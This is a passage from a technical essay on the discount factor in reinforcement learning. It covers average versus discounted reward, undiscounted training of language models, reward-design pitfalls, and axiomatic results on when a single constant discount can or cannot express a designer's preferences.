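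Common algorithms don't maximise it, but pick the action with the highest discounted value in the current state. Naik and colleagues give an example, much like the two parcels in the corridor, in which the agent's choice depends on γ. They conclude that the discount in these algorithms "actually changes the problem being solved".

The title of Naik and colleagues' paper is stronger than its argument supports. Abel and colleagues rank policies by expected discounted return from the starting state, which gives each policy a single number and so makes the best available policy well defined. Naik and colleagues reject this ranking because a long-lived agent may never see its starting state again, so early rewards shouldn't get special weight. That is a judgement about what the agent's objective should be, and someone who wants results soon could reasonably disagree. Average reward also ignores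 any finite stretch of time, so a warehouse robot that wastes its first million steps can score the same as one that works properly from the start.

Some papers still argue for average reward. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) repeats many of these criticisms of discounting and adds that moving γ towards 1 weakens the contraction and slows convergence.

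### Language models mostly train without a discount

Language models are an exception to the habit of discounting. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1. The model produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often gets a single reward at the end, for example for a correct answer. Responses have a limited length, so the sum of rewards is finite without a discount. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes the same convention for language models that act over many steps.

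When the only reward comes at the end of an answer, discounting favors shorter answers. At γ = 0.999 per token, a correct answer keeps about 37% of its reward if it is 1,000 tokens long and under 1% if it is 5,000 tokens long. At γ = 1, both get the full reward. The survey says that using γ below 1 to limit length is largely unexplored.

Some recent work on agents that use tools or take many turns has brought back the discount, usually applying it per turn instead of per token. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) discounts rewards from turn to turn and calls the right choice of γ crucial. *GEM* (2025) reports an experiment in which a small language model had to guess a number between 1 and 50 and was told after each guess whether the answer was higher or lower. With smaller values of γ, the model used fewer turns and moved towards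 binary search, the best strategy. The paper adds that this incentive doesn't work with GRPO, a common training method for language models, so people who use GRPO have tuned the maximum number of turns instead.

That incentive can reduce accuracy on harder tasks. *ProCredit* (2026) shows that each extra turn shrinks the discounted value of later rewards by a fraction 1−γ, or 5% at γ = 0.95, which lowers the credit for earlier turns. It compares a run that passes checks at turns 2, 5 and 8 with a slower run that passes them at turns 4, 10 and 16. If each check pays 1, the return from the first turn is 2.46 for the fast run and 1.95 for the slow one, while at γ = 1 both get 3. Models trained with discounting used fewer turns but lost accuracy, mostly on medium and hard tasks, which need more turns.

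γ = 1 remains the norm. In these experiments, a lower γ changed the models' objective by rewarding them for finishing quickly.

### The agent optimises what it is given

The same thing can happen to a designer who lowers γ only to make training stable. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 5 now or work towards a reward of 100 that arrives after 300 steps. At γ = 0.99 the later reward is worth 100 × 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9, so the agent takes the 5. At γ = 0.995 it is worth about 22, so the agent waits. If the designer cares about total reward, the agent trained at γ = 0.99 gets her 5 when she could have had 100. Better training doesn't help, because an agent that has learned the exact discounted values at γ = 0.99 still takes the 5.

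Yin and colleagues produced a more striking failure. Their agent earned 1 for every step it kept a pole balanced, so at γ = 0.99, balancing forever was worth 100. They assigned a value of 100.1 to the state where the pole has fallen, and one of the two algorithms they tested learned to drop the pole within ten steps. At γ = 0.999, balancing forever would be worth 1,000, so the same 100.1 would not make dropping the pole worthwhile.

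A natural reply from people who see γ as a setting is to move it close enough to 1. This works well if the task has a known maximum length and training stays stable. The designer can then use γ = 1, as language-model developers do, and the training objective is the total reward. Over 1,000 steps, γ = 0.999 comes fairly close to this, although a reward at the end still counts for only 37% of an immediate one. In tasks that never end, every environment with finitely many states and actions has a critical discount above which the best discounted policy also maximises average reward. But Naik and colleagues point out that this critical value depends on details of the environment that the designer usually doesn't know, and that most algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1.

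The other reply is to keep a separate evaluation objective and choose the training discount whose policy scores best on it. Jiang and colleagues held back part of the data, planned at several values of γ, and kept the value whose policy did best on the held-back data at the evaluation discount. The loss was close to that of the best fixed γ at every data size they tried. This method works only if at least one of the candidate values leads to a good policy. If the designer tries only 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, all three agents take the 5.

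The tests also need to include the delays the agent will meet later. Suppose the large reward always arrives within 50 steps during testing. At γ = 0.99 it is worth at least 60, so the agent waits for it and passes. If the agent is then deployed where the delay is 300 steps, it takes the reward of 5 instead. This happens because the evaluation chose among policies without changing what the agent was trained to maximise.

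Using a separate evaluation objective also doesn't explain where that objective comes from. In Jiang and colleagues' setup, the problem specifies an evaluation discount that the planner can't change, so only the training discount is a setting. Evaluating by total reward is also a choice about time, since it counts a reward of 100 in 300 steps as exactly as good as 100 now.

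## The view that the discount is half of the objective

On a third view of the discount, the weight given to later rewards is part of what people want from the agent, just as the rewards are, so a designer who has written down only the reward function R hasn't finished stating the task.

Subramani and colleagues build this view into their definitions by letting γ vary along with R, whereas Abel and colleagues give the designer a fixed γ. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) also attaches a discount to each objective, so one agent may serve objectives with different discounts.

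This view would be correct but unimportant if a designer could always compensate for a fixed γ by changing the reward function. Whether that is possible depends on what the designer wants to express.

### Knox's argument about discounting

In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox discusses three ways designers end up with the wrong objective when designing rewards. They add rewards as hints about how to behave, adjust rewards by trial and error, or discount future rewards. Knox and MacGlashan also wrote a 2024 workshop paper on the subject, *How to Specify Reinforcement Learning Objectives*.

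He separates a "problem-side" discount from an "algorithmic" one, which correspond to the evaluation and training discounts described earlier. This distinction resolves much of the disagreement with people who see γ as a setting, because engineers can lower the algorithmic discount to stabilise training while the problem-side discount remains part of the objective.

The problem-side discount can change which policy is optimal. In a small example, an agent chooses between two loops that each bring it back to the same state after two steps. The left loop gives rewards of 1 and then 0, and the right loop gives 0 and then 2. Going left forever has a return of 1/(1−γ²) and going right forever has a return of 2γ/(1−γ²), so left is better when γ is below 0.5 and right is better when it is above 0.5. Knox adds the intuitive argument that if γ never affected which policies are optimal, everyone would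 set it to 0, and agents would never have to work out which earlier action led to a later reward.

He advises leaving all episodic tasks, meaning tasks that end, undiscounted on the problem side. His first reason is that people don't evaluate outcomes with exponential discounting, so using it appears to reduce alignment. His second is that discounting makes returns harder to interpret.

How people weigh delays is an empirical question, but arithmetic supports the point about interpretation. Suppose a robot gets −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. Without a discount, its return is minus the number of steps, so maximising expected return minimises the average time to the goal. With a discount factor γ below 1, a trip of T steps has a return of −(1−γᵀ)/(1−γ), which doesn't correspond to anything people normally measure.

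The discount also changes what the robot does, so a designer who looked only at the reward function would misunderstand the task. Say one route always takes 50 steps and another takes either 10 or 100, with equal probability. The first route is faster on average (50 steps against 55), but at γ = 0.99 the expected returns are −39.5 and −36.5, so the robot takes the second. The same problem arises when the reward is 1 for winning a game. Without discounting, the expected return equals the probability of winning, but at γ = 0.99 a 50% chance of winning after 30 moves is worth 0.37 and a 60% chance of winning after 100 moves is worth only 0.22.

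Knox calls exponential discounting "a seemingly necessary evil" for tasks that never end, because it keeps returns finite and encourages the agent to collect rewards sooner.

Earlier work by the same researcher suggests that setting γ = 1 for every episodic task can also cause trouble. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone asked how an agent that learns from a human trainer's rewards should discount future rewards so that it performs the task the trainer has in mind. Trainers tend to give positive rewards, which leads to what Knox and Stone call a "positive circuits" problem when γ is high. If a loop of actions earns a positive total reward, the agent may prefer repeating it to finishing the task.

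A grid world from Knox's lecture shows how this can happen. The agent gets 1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move, and the episode ends at the goal. If the agent is one step away, finishing earns 1. Stepping back and forth forever earns 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, which is worth γ/(1−γ²). This exceeds 1 when γ is above about 0.618, so the agent then never reaches the goal. If the reward is −1 per step instead, the agent heads for the goal at any γ above 0. So γ = 1 works well with the second reward function but badly with the first, which is a reason to choose the discount and the reward function together.

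### Which environments make the best policy depend on γ

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, worked out exactly which deterministic environments allow a choice like the one between the two loops. They needed the result to study how an agent's incentives change with its time preference. They assign rewards only to states, and they define a state's children as the states an agent can reach from it in one step.

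Their Theorem 5.3 is about a state s₀ with two children, which I'll call "near" and "gateway", and a third state, "prize", which is a child of gateway but not of near.

 
Some reward function makes the best action in s₀ depend on γ exactly when s₀ has such children and at least one of these conditions holds:

- The agent can't move from s₀ to prize in one step.
- The agent can neither stay in near nor move from near to gateway.

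The best policy can depend on γ if and only if, under some reward function, the agent must choose between a smaller immediate reward and a larger delayed one.

For example, suppose a robot in a hall can stay there or go to a garden, and in the garden it can stay or leave through a one-way gate to the street. The hall counts as near, since the robot can remain in it, the garden is the gateway and the street is the prize. The robot can't get from the hall to the street in one step, so the theorem applies. If each step in the hall gives a reward of 1, each step in the garden 0 and each step in the street 2, the robot should stay in the hall when γ is below 0.5 and leave when γ is above it. But if an agent can get from every state to every state in one step, all states have the same children, and the theorem implies that the best policy doesn't depend on γ. The agent should always go to the state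 with the highest reward.

Turner and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that a γ close to 1 is always high enough. They describe a four-state environment in which, for any γ below 1, some reward function has a different best policy at a higher γ. The agent can either stay in a nearby state that gives a reward of r at every step or pass through a state with no reward to reach one that gives a reward of 1 at every step. Counting from the next step, the discounted returns are r/(1−γ) and γ/(1−γ). If r = 0.995, the nearby state is the better choice at γ = 0.99, but the farther one is better at any γ above 0.995.

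The theorem keeps R fixed and varies γ. A designer who has to use a particular γ instead needs to know whether some other R would produce the behaviour she wants. The next three results don't come from these papers, but a reader can check each by hand.

### Another reward function can restore the best policy

Suppose a designer likes the optimal policies of a pair (R, γ) but has to train at a different discount, g. Let V(s) be the highest expected return from state s under the original pair. She can use the reward function

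R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + (γ − g)·V(s′)

At discount g, the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state is R′ + gV(s′). This equals R + γV(s′), the same quantity as in the original problem, so V is still the optimal value and the same actions are best.

In the example with two loops, take γ = 0.9 and g = 0.2. With the original rewards, an agent with a discount factor of 0.2 goes left. The new reward function gives about 7.37 for entering the right loop and 6.97 for entering the left one, so the agent goes right, as it would have with the original rewards and a discount factor of 0.9.

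A designer who cares only about which policies are optimal therefore loses nothing by fixing the discount. Turner and colleagues have a related result for rewards on states. If a pattern of state visits is uniquely optimal for some reward function and some discount, then at every discount it has a positive probability of being optimal under randomly drawn rewards.

But the designer needs V to write R′, so she has to solve the original problem first. A variant of the earlier ±1 reward, with 0 in place of −1, encodes the answer more explicitly. It works at any γ above 0 in a task that never ends. In a task that ends, it can fail, as the grid world shows, and the designer should use 0 and −1 instead. Knox points out that adding a constant to every reward is harmless if all trajectories from a given state have the same length.

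A reward function that copies the optimal policy doesn't carry over to other environments. If someone moves the goal in the grid world, a reward for walking towards the old location leads the agent to the wrong place, whereas a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal still describes the task correctly. R′ has the same weakness, since V depends on how the old environment worked. The original pair (R, γ) might have carried over unchanged.

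### Rankings of trajectories

Now consider someone who wants to rank courses of events. There is one state and two actions, "eat" with reward e and "wait" with reward w. The person likes eating, so e is larger than w. She also prefers two meals that start one step from now to a single meal now, with waiting at all other times. The return of the two later meals minus the return of the single meal is

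(e − w)(γ + γ² − 1)

This is positive only if γ is above about 0.618. At γ = 0.5 the second factor is −0.25, so every reward function that favours eating ranks the single meal higher, and increasing e widens the gap.

The coin dispenser from earlier failed for the same reason, but this example also shows what R and γ each determine. The reward function can only determine whether eating is better than waiting, worse or equally good. If it gives eating a higher reward than waiting, γ determines the ranking of every pair of trajectories.

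When γ is below 0.5, its exact value doesn't affect how the agent ranks trajectories. A meal now is worth more than meals at all later steps combined, because γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ) is less than 1. So between two trajectories, the agent prefers the one with a meal at the first step where they differ.

Every value of γ from 0.5 upwards gives a different ranking. For each one, there is a set of later steps whose weights add up to exactly 1. Going through the later steps in order and including each one unless it would push the sum above 1 produces such a set, because the remaining steps always have enough total weight to bring the sum to 1. An agent with that γ is indifferent between one meal now and a meal at each of the chosen steps, while an agent with any higher γ prefers the later meals. A designer who has to use γ = 0.9 can therefore get only one of the rankings that favour eating,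 and no reward function will give her the ranking for γ = 0.95.

She can get around this by including the step number t in the state, so that the reward can grow over time to offset the discount. To reproduce the ranking for 0.9 at γ = 0.5, she multiplies the rewards at step t by (0.9/0.5)ᵗ = 1.8ᵗ, and the weight becomes 0.5ᵗ × 1.8ᵗ = 0.9ᵗ. By step 100, though, this multiplier is about 3 × 10²⁵. Reproducing the ranking for 0.999 at γ = 0.99 takes less growth, a factor of about 8,500 over 1,000 steps. If the task never ends, the state also needs infinitely many values and the rewards have no upper bound, so the usual convergence guarantees no longer apply.

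Including part of the history in the state can be enough to get a single comparison right. If the state includes the last action, the designer can give a reward of 1 for a meal and 3 for a second meal in a row. At γ = 0.5, the two later meals are worth 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than the 1 for a meal now. But this reward also changes how the agent ranks many other trajectories.

### Rankings of policies

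The strongest case against fixing γ concerns rankings of policies, because it leaves the state alone and needs only the hall, the garden and the street. Consider three policies:

- **A** stays in the hall forever.
- **B** goes to the garden and stays there.
- **C** goes to the garden and then leaves for the street.

The robot's owner wants it in the garden. She ranks B above A and C and is indifferent between those two. She also has to compare two policies that involve chance, D and E. Under D, the robot stays in the hall with probability 3/4 at each step and otherwise goes to the garden, where it stays for good. Under E, it goes to the garden immediately, then stays there with probability 1/2 at each step and otherwise leaves for the street. On average, the robot takes four steps to leave the hall under D and spends two steps in the garden under E.

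Write J for a policy's expected return and h for the reward for staying in the hall. At the first step, D either stays, which earns h and leaves it in the same position one step later, or starts doing what B does:

J(D) = 0.75·(h + γJ(D)) + 0.25·J(B)

Since A earns h forever, h = (1−γ)J(A). Substituting this and solving for J(D) gives

J(D) = [0.75(1−γ)·J(A) + 0.25·J(B)] / (1 − 0.75γ)

This is a weighted average of the returns of A and B, with a weight of 0.25/(1−0.75γ) on B. By the same method, J(E) is a weighted average of the returns of B and C, with a weight of 0.5(1−γ)/(1−0.5γ) on B. Because A and C have equal returns, whichever of D and E has the larger weight on B must rank higher.

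| γ | D's weight on B | E's weight on B | Higher-ranked policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.294 | 0.444 | E |
| 0.423 | 0.366 | 0.366 | tie |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.333 | D |
| 0.9 | 0.769 | 0.091 | D |

The exact switching point is 1 − √(1/3). The weights do not depend on the rewards, so once the owner has settled how A, B and C compare, the reward function cannot change the choice between D and E. If she prefers D because it keeps the robot in the garden permanently, no reward function can represent her preferences at γ = 0.2.

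The problem also arises at discount factors that engineers commonly use, though few people train at γ = 0.2. Suppose one policy leaves the hall with probability 0.1% per step and then stays in the garden forever. Another goes to the garden immediately and leaves it with probability 1% per step. At γ = 0.99, their weights on B are 0.09 and 0.50, so the second policy ranks higher. At γ = 0.999, the weights are 0.50 and 0.09, so the first ranks higher.

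The same is true of any two discounts. Raising γ increases the weight on B for policies like D and reduces it for policies like E, and one can place the switching point anywhere between 0 and 1 by adjusting the probabilities. Each γ therefore gives a different ranking in which A ties with C and B is better than both. There are infinitely many such rankings, and a designer with a fixed γ can express only one of them. Abel and colleagues' Proposition 4.2 doesn't address cases like this, because its proof uses a task that fails at every γ.

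An owner who sees A and C as only roughly equal has the same problem. At γ = 0.2, a reward function can rank D above E only if it places A more than 21% of the way from C up to B.

If the owner compares only deterministic policies, however, she has just A, B and C to rank, and a reward function can put them in any order at any γ above 0. Fixing γ rules out some rankings in this environment only when she also cares about policies that randomise. Many learning algorithms produce such policies during training, since they gradually adjust the probability of each action.

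### What no discount below 1 can express

Even when γ can be chosen freely, reward functions can't express every ranking of policies. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 formalisms for stating objectives. They call one formalism at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of stationary policies that the other can.

Three of the alternatives to discounted Markov reward help in understanding time. Limit-average reward is the long-run average reward per step, described earlier. Linear temporal logic uses a formula about the whole trajectory, such as "the agent never enters the pit", and ranks policies by the probability that the formula is true. Reward machines still use discounting, but they add a finite memory so that rewards can depend on what happened earlier in the trajectory.

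Proposition 3.5 gives a ranking of policies that limit-average reward and temporal logic can express but Markov rewards and reward machines can't. At each step in the starting state, the agent can stay or move to a second state from which it never returns. Let α be its probability of moving. The policy with α = 0 ranks first, and all other policies are tied below it.

With limit-average reward, the designer can give a reward of 1 for each step in the starting state. If α = 0, the average is 1. If α is positive, however small, the agent eventually moves to the second state and receives no reward for the rest of an infinite trajectory, so the average is 0. Similarly, the temporal logic formula "the agent never reaches the second state" is true with probability 1 if α = 0 and with probability 0 if α is positive.

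Discounted returns can't jump like this. Rewards far in the future carry almost no weight, so a tiny change in α causes only a tiny change in the expected return. If every positive α has the same return as moving immediately, then α = 0 must have that return too. For example, if each step in the starting state gives a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the return is 100 for α = 0, about 99 for α = 0.0001, about 50 for α = 0.01 and 1 for moving immediately. The proof also covers reward machines, so the kind of finite memory that helped with the meals doesn't help here.

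It isn't obvious that anyone should want this ranking. If the second state is an irreversible disaster, it makes some sense to treat any constant risk of it as unacceptable, because the disaster is certain to happen eventually. But the ranking also treats a risk of one in a trillion per step as no better than immediate disaster, and most people would prefer the delay. The jump disappears for an agent with a limited lifetime. Over 1,000 steps, an agent with α = 0.0001 has a 90% chance of never moving. Subramani and colleagues ask whether the objectives that their formalisms can't express are reasonable.

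Their definition of discounted reward also excludes γ = 1, where a Markov reward function can express the ranking in question. Suppose the agent gets −1 for moving to the second state and 0 for everything else. Its expected undiscounted total is then 0 if α = 0 and −1 if α is positive, which gives that ranking. This supports Knox's advice, although at γ = 1 the designer has to choose rewards whose totals are finite.

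Limit-average reward doesn't depend on what happens in any finite stretch of time, so it can't express a preference between the two routes in Proposition 3.7, which soon merge into a state where the agent remains forever. A reward function with a discount factor can express that preference by giving a reward of 1 on the first step of the better route. Temporal logic can also distinguish the routes, but its formulas are either true or false, so it can't rank three deterministic policies from best to worst in a deterministic environment.

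Another comparison helps explain why fixing γ limits what a reward function can express. Some of the 17 formalisms rank policies by an arbitrary function of their occupancy measures. Subramani and colleagues prove that, for any γ above 0, two stationary policies have the same occupancy measure only if they produce the same probabilities over trajectories. In the hall, for example, the entry for staying in D's occupancy measure is three times the entry for going to the garden at every γ, so we can infer that D stays with probability 3/4.

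An occupancy measure calculated at γ = 0.2 is enough to reconstruct D and E completely, so some function of it ranks D above E. A reward function can't do this because it can only multiply each entry by a number and add up the results. This restriction to weighted sums is why the discount matters so much in ordinary reinforcement learning. Without the restriction, the choice of γ would be unimportant, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms are too hard to optimise in general. They also assume a constant discount and leave discounts that vary between transitions for future work.

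## The view that one constant discount is too narrow

A constant γ shrinks the weight of the future by the same proportion at every step, whatever the agent has just done. Some researchers think this is too restrictive, even if the designer can choose γ freely. They let the discount depend on the state and action, and several have tried to work out what kind of discounting rational preferences imply.

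### A discount for each transition

White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, gives each transition its own discount γ(s, a, s′), a number from 0 to 1. The weight of a reward is the product of the discounts on all the transitions before it. With γₜ for the discount on the transition at step t,

G = r₀ + γ₀r₁ + γ₀γ₁r₂ + …

If all the discounts are equal, this is the ordinary return. If they differ, they can represent risks that a constant can't. For the robot that is more likely to fall near a staircase, the discount could be 0.9 near the stairs and 0.999 elsewhere.

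White separates the task from the environment and treats the discount, like the rewards, as part of the task. Two agents in the same office can then have different discounts as well as different destinations.

A discount of 0 ends an episode. Her example is a row of three states in which every step gives a reward of -1. Moving right from the last state completes the task and takes the agent back to the start. If the discount on that transition is 0 and all the others are 1, later rewards don't count, so the designer doesn't need to add an artificial final state. This wouldn't work if the discount depended only on the state the agent enters. The start would then need a discount of 0, so turning back to it from the middle state would also end the episode, with a total reward of -1. Completing the task from the middle state gives a total of -2, so the agent would turn back.

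White also tested discounts between 0 and 1, using a simulated taxi that picks up a passenger and drops her off. Each step gives a reward of −1, except a successful pickup or drop-off, and turning adds a small penalty that doubles when the passenger is on board. With a discount of 0 at the pickup, the taxi took the route to the passenger with the smallest penalty, regardless of which way it would face afterwards, and its total reward was −8. With 0.1 at the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, it approached from a better direction and got −7.7. In theory, a constant discount should also give the better route, but White found that numerical imprecision led to a worse one. This result is evidence that varying discounts can make learning easier, but not that anyone's preferences require them.

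### What rational preferences imply

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, addresses preferences directly. He assumes that a designer can rank prospects, where a prospect is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there. He doesn't start from trajectories because it is unclear how to judge one in which the agent took a terrible risk and got lucky. He also assumes that the ranking doesn't depend on the time or on what happened earlier. It then has to satisfy seven axioms, which in plain words are:

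- The designer never prefers X to Y and also Y to X.
- If she doesn't prefer X to Y, and doesn't prefer Y to Z, she doesn't prefer X to Z.
- If she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a gamble that includes X to the same gamble with Y in its place.
- If she ranks X above Y and Y above Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.
- She is indifferent between policies that produce exactly the same process from the starting state.
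- She ranks the plans for what to do after an action in the same way before the action as after it. This is called dynamic consistency.
- Following a policy for n steps and then switching to another becomes as good as never switching, as n grows.

The first four axioms are a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for expected utility. Anyone whose preferences satisfy them ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function U. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for the same temperatures.

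The discount comes from dynamic consistency. Take a particular state s and action a. The designer has one utility scale for plans before the action and another for the same plans after it, and both scales rank all gambles over plans in the same way. They can therefore differ only in zero point and unit, so the utility before the action is a constant plus a positive multiple of the expected utility after it:

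U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)]

Here Π is the plan for the following steps. The constant R(s, a) acts as a reward and the multiple Γ(s, a) as a discount. Under the axioms, Γ can vary with the state and action, and a constant γ is the special case in which it doesn't.

Γ can exceed 1, as long as the distant future has a negligible effect on value. In one of Pitis's examples, a walker tries to stay on a high path but half the time slips to a position worth 80. Each attempt gives a reward of 25 and has Γ = 1.2. The value of always trying again satisfies U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80), so U = 182.5. This value is finite because the walker stays on the path only half the time, and 1.2 × 0.5 is less than 1.

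### Preferences that no constant discount fits

Pitis's main example has three parallel paths along a cliff, which go on forever. In this version the walker doesn't slip. She can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. He assigns these utilities:

| Plan | Starting on the high path | Starting on the middle path |
|---|---|---|
| Go down to the low path without delay | 70 | 80 |
| Wait one step, then go down | 60 | 70 |
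| Never go down | 50 | 0 |

Walking on the low path forever has a utility of 100.

Gambles that are as good as waiting one step determine the discounts. On the high path, waiting one step is as good as a coin flip between going down now and never going down, since 60 is halfway between 70 and 50, so the discount for a step along that path must be 0.5. On the middle path, waiting one step is as good as an 87.5% chance of going down now and a 12.5% chance of never going down, since 0.875 × 80 = 70, so the discount there must be 0.875.

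Suppose a designer uses a constant γ and chooses rewards that give the right utilities for going down, with or without the one-step wait. The reward for a step along the high path must then be 60 − 70γ, and for a step along the middle path 70 − 80γ. The middle path's reward is higher by 10(1−γ), so walking there forever is worth 10 more than walking on the high path forever, at every γ. At γ = 0.9, the values are −20 for the middle path and −30 for the high path. But the walker values the middle path 50 less than the high one.

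Pitis remarks that nothing about these utilities looks irrational at a glance, and they satisfy all seven axioms. But he picked the numbers to make the point, so the example shows that rational preferences can require more than one discount without showing that many people have such preferences.

### Keeping the best policy but not the rest

Earlier we saw that a designer can carry an optimal policy over to a different constant discount by changing the rewards. Pitis proves the same for his more general utilities. Write U* for the utility of acting optimally. For any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, the reward function

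R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ · E[U*(s′)]

makes the same policy optimal and gives it the correct value in every state. On the cliff, this formula produces the rewards just described. The best plan is to go down without delay, and an agent with these rewards learns to do that.

A constant γ causes trouble when an agent doesn't reach the optimum. The walker loses 20 if she never leaves the high path, which is worth 50 while the best plan is worth 70, and she loses 80 if she never leaves the middle path. In the problem with a constant γ, both mistakes lose 10/(1−γ), or 100 at γ = 0.9. That objective therefore doesn't favor correcting the serious mistake before the mild one, which matters if training stops early.

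Pitis derives a formula for such errors. In an environment with finitely many states, the gap between a policy's true utility and its value in the constant-γ problem is a linear function of how far the policy falls short of the optimum in each state. The gap disappears at the optimum, but an imperfect policy with a smaller shortfall in the constant-γ problem can still have a larger true loss than another imperfect policy.

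### From prospects to histories

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, reach almost the same recursion with fewer assumptions. They start from gambles over finite trajectories and add a single axiom, memorylessness, to the von Neumann–Morgenstern ones. It requires that a person who compares possible futures from a given state can ignore how the agent got there. The utility of a transition t followed by a trajectory τ is then

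u(t, then τ) = r(t) + m(t) · u(τ)

so each transition has a reward and a positive multiplier.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, to get the plain sum of rewards, with every multiplier equal to 1. Suppose an agent can take a scenic route (reward 2, multiplier 0.5) or a direct one (reward 1, multiplier 1) to the same place, and then gets a follow-up worth 10 or 8. The scenic route is better by itself, and so is the follow-up worth 10. But the two together are worth 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7, while the direct route with the lesser follow-up is worth 1 + 8 = 9. Additivity rules out this reversal, which memorylessness allows. They suggest checking whether a task can be optimised part by part before assuming that summed rewards are enough.

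Bowling and colleagues express the condition as an axiom about the discount itself. They consider histories of observations and actions, in any environment. Let A and B be any two gambles over finite histories and t any transition, and let t·A mean that t happens first and a history from A follows. Their axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires the person to be indifferent between these two gambles:

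- t·A with probability 1/(1+γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1+γ(t)), and otherwise A

Setting their expected utilities equal and rearranging gives

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

In other words, putting t in front of both options multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t). Suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 4, and t has a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.5. Then t·A is worth 6 and t·B is worth 3, so the difference falls from 6 to 3. Both gambles in the axiom are worth 5.33.

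Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy this axiom and the von Neumann–Morgenstern ones if and only if they come from a Markov reward function with a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 for each transition t. A constant discount also requires γ(t) to be the same for every t, so that the same odds make the person indifferent whichever transition comes first. If γ(t) is always 1, the odds are even, and the person doesn't care which of two histories a transition delays. This case covers total and average reward.

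Rationality does not obviously require the odds to be the same for every transition. Pitis wrote in 2019 that he knew of no study that directly justified a constant discount as a model of rational preferences in general. Some people's preferences might still fit a constant discount, but a designer who assumes that they do is making an empirical guess.

Bowling and colleagues allow White's discounts to be 0, but Pitis requires a positive multiplier. If a step has a discount of 0, the designer doesn't care before the step what comes after it, yet she may care once the step is over, which violates dynamic consistency. Pitis instead represents the end of an episode with a final state that repeats forever.

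### Reasons to doubt the axioms

Many ordinary instructions break the axioms. Suppose a delivery company wants as many deliveries as possible, provided the chance of breaking something is at most 10%. Plan A makes 4 deliveries with no risk, and plan B makes 10 with a 15% risk, so the company chooses A. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the robot carries out the plan or stays at home. Plan B's overall risk falls to 7.5%, which is within the limit, and it makes 5 deliveries on average compared with 2 for plan A, so the company chooses B. The axiom about gambles requires the company to stick with A. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example and conclude that such constrained objectives don't always count as goals in their sense.

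The company might well reply that its rule is sensible and the axiom is wrong. It could instead accept that a hard limit is a crude substitute for a trade-off between deliveries and breakages, which a reward function could express. The theorems don't show which reply is right, because they assume the axioms.

Psychologists have also found that people's choices often violate expected utility theory. Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. This is fair, but a designer usually has to infer the goal from choices or stated preferences, and the theorems don't help if those are inconsistent.

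Preferences between prospects are also difficult to ask about. Pitis admits that an agent only ever chooses between prospects that start from the same state, and he imagines a designer who chooses without knowing which state the agent will be in. This problem affects the cliff example less than it may seem, because each of the gambles that determine its two discounts involves a single starting path.

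More general discounts make the objective harder to specify and to optimise. With four states and three actions, a discount for each state and action means 12 numbers instead of one. Pitis points out that small errors in them matter, since raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 makes a constant stream of rewards worth 11% more. The right discount also depends on how long a time step is. White's analysis of convergence covers discounts up to 1, and Pitis leaves a rigorous treatment of discounts above 1 to later work.

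Letting the discount vary by transition also doesn't make every inexpressible task expressible. Abel and colleagues' XOR task violates Bowling and colleagues' axiom for any γ(t), because the discount for a transition doesn't depend on what the agent does in the other state.

### Several time preferences at once

Suppose a household robot serves two people who like the same good but are not equally patient, one with γ = 0.9 and the other with γ = 0.5. If the robot averages their returns, it weights a unit of the good at step t by (0.9ᵗ + 0.5ᵗ)/2.

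| Step | Weight at γ = 0.9 | Weight at γ = 0.5 | Average | Average relative to the step before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.427 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.001 | 0.175 | 0.90 |
| 11 | 0.314 | 0.0005 | 0.157 | 0.90 |

The average shrinks at a declining rate, from 30% over the first step to about 10% per step later, because the impatient person's weights soon become negligible.

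This can reverse a choice. Offered 1 unit now or 1.2 units at the next step, the robot takes the 1 unit, since 1.2 × 0.7 is only 0.84. If both options are moved ten steps later, it prefers to wait for the larger one, because 1.2 × 0.157 = 0.189 is more than 0.175. But when the tenth step arrives and the robot recomputes its weights, the 1 unit is immediate again, and the robot takes it.

In a 2023 paper, Pitis gives an example in which adding returns with different discounts leads an agent to a bad outcome. At each step, the agent can play, for a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, or work, for a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The summed return is 3.00 for working forever, 1.00 for playing forever, 3.20 for playing once and then working forever, and 3.18 for playing twice first. The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the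 same choice and makes the same plan, so it plays forever, which is the worst of the four options.

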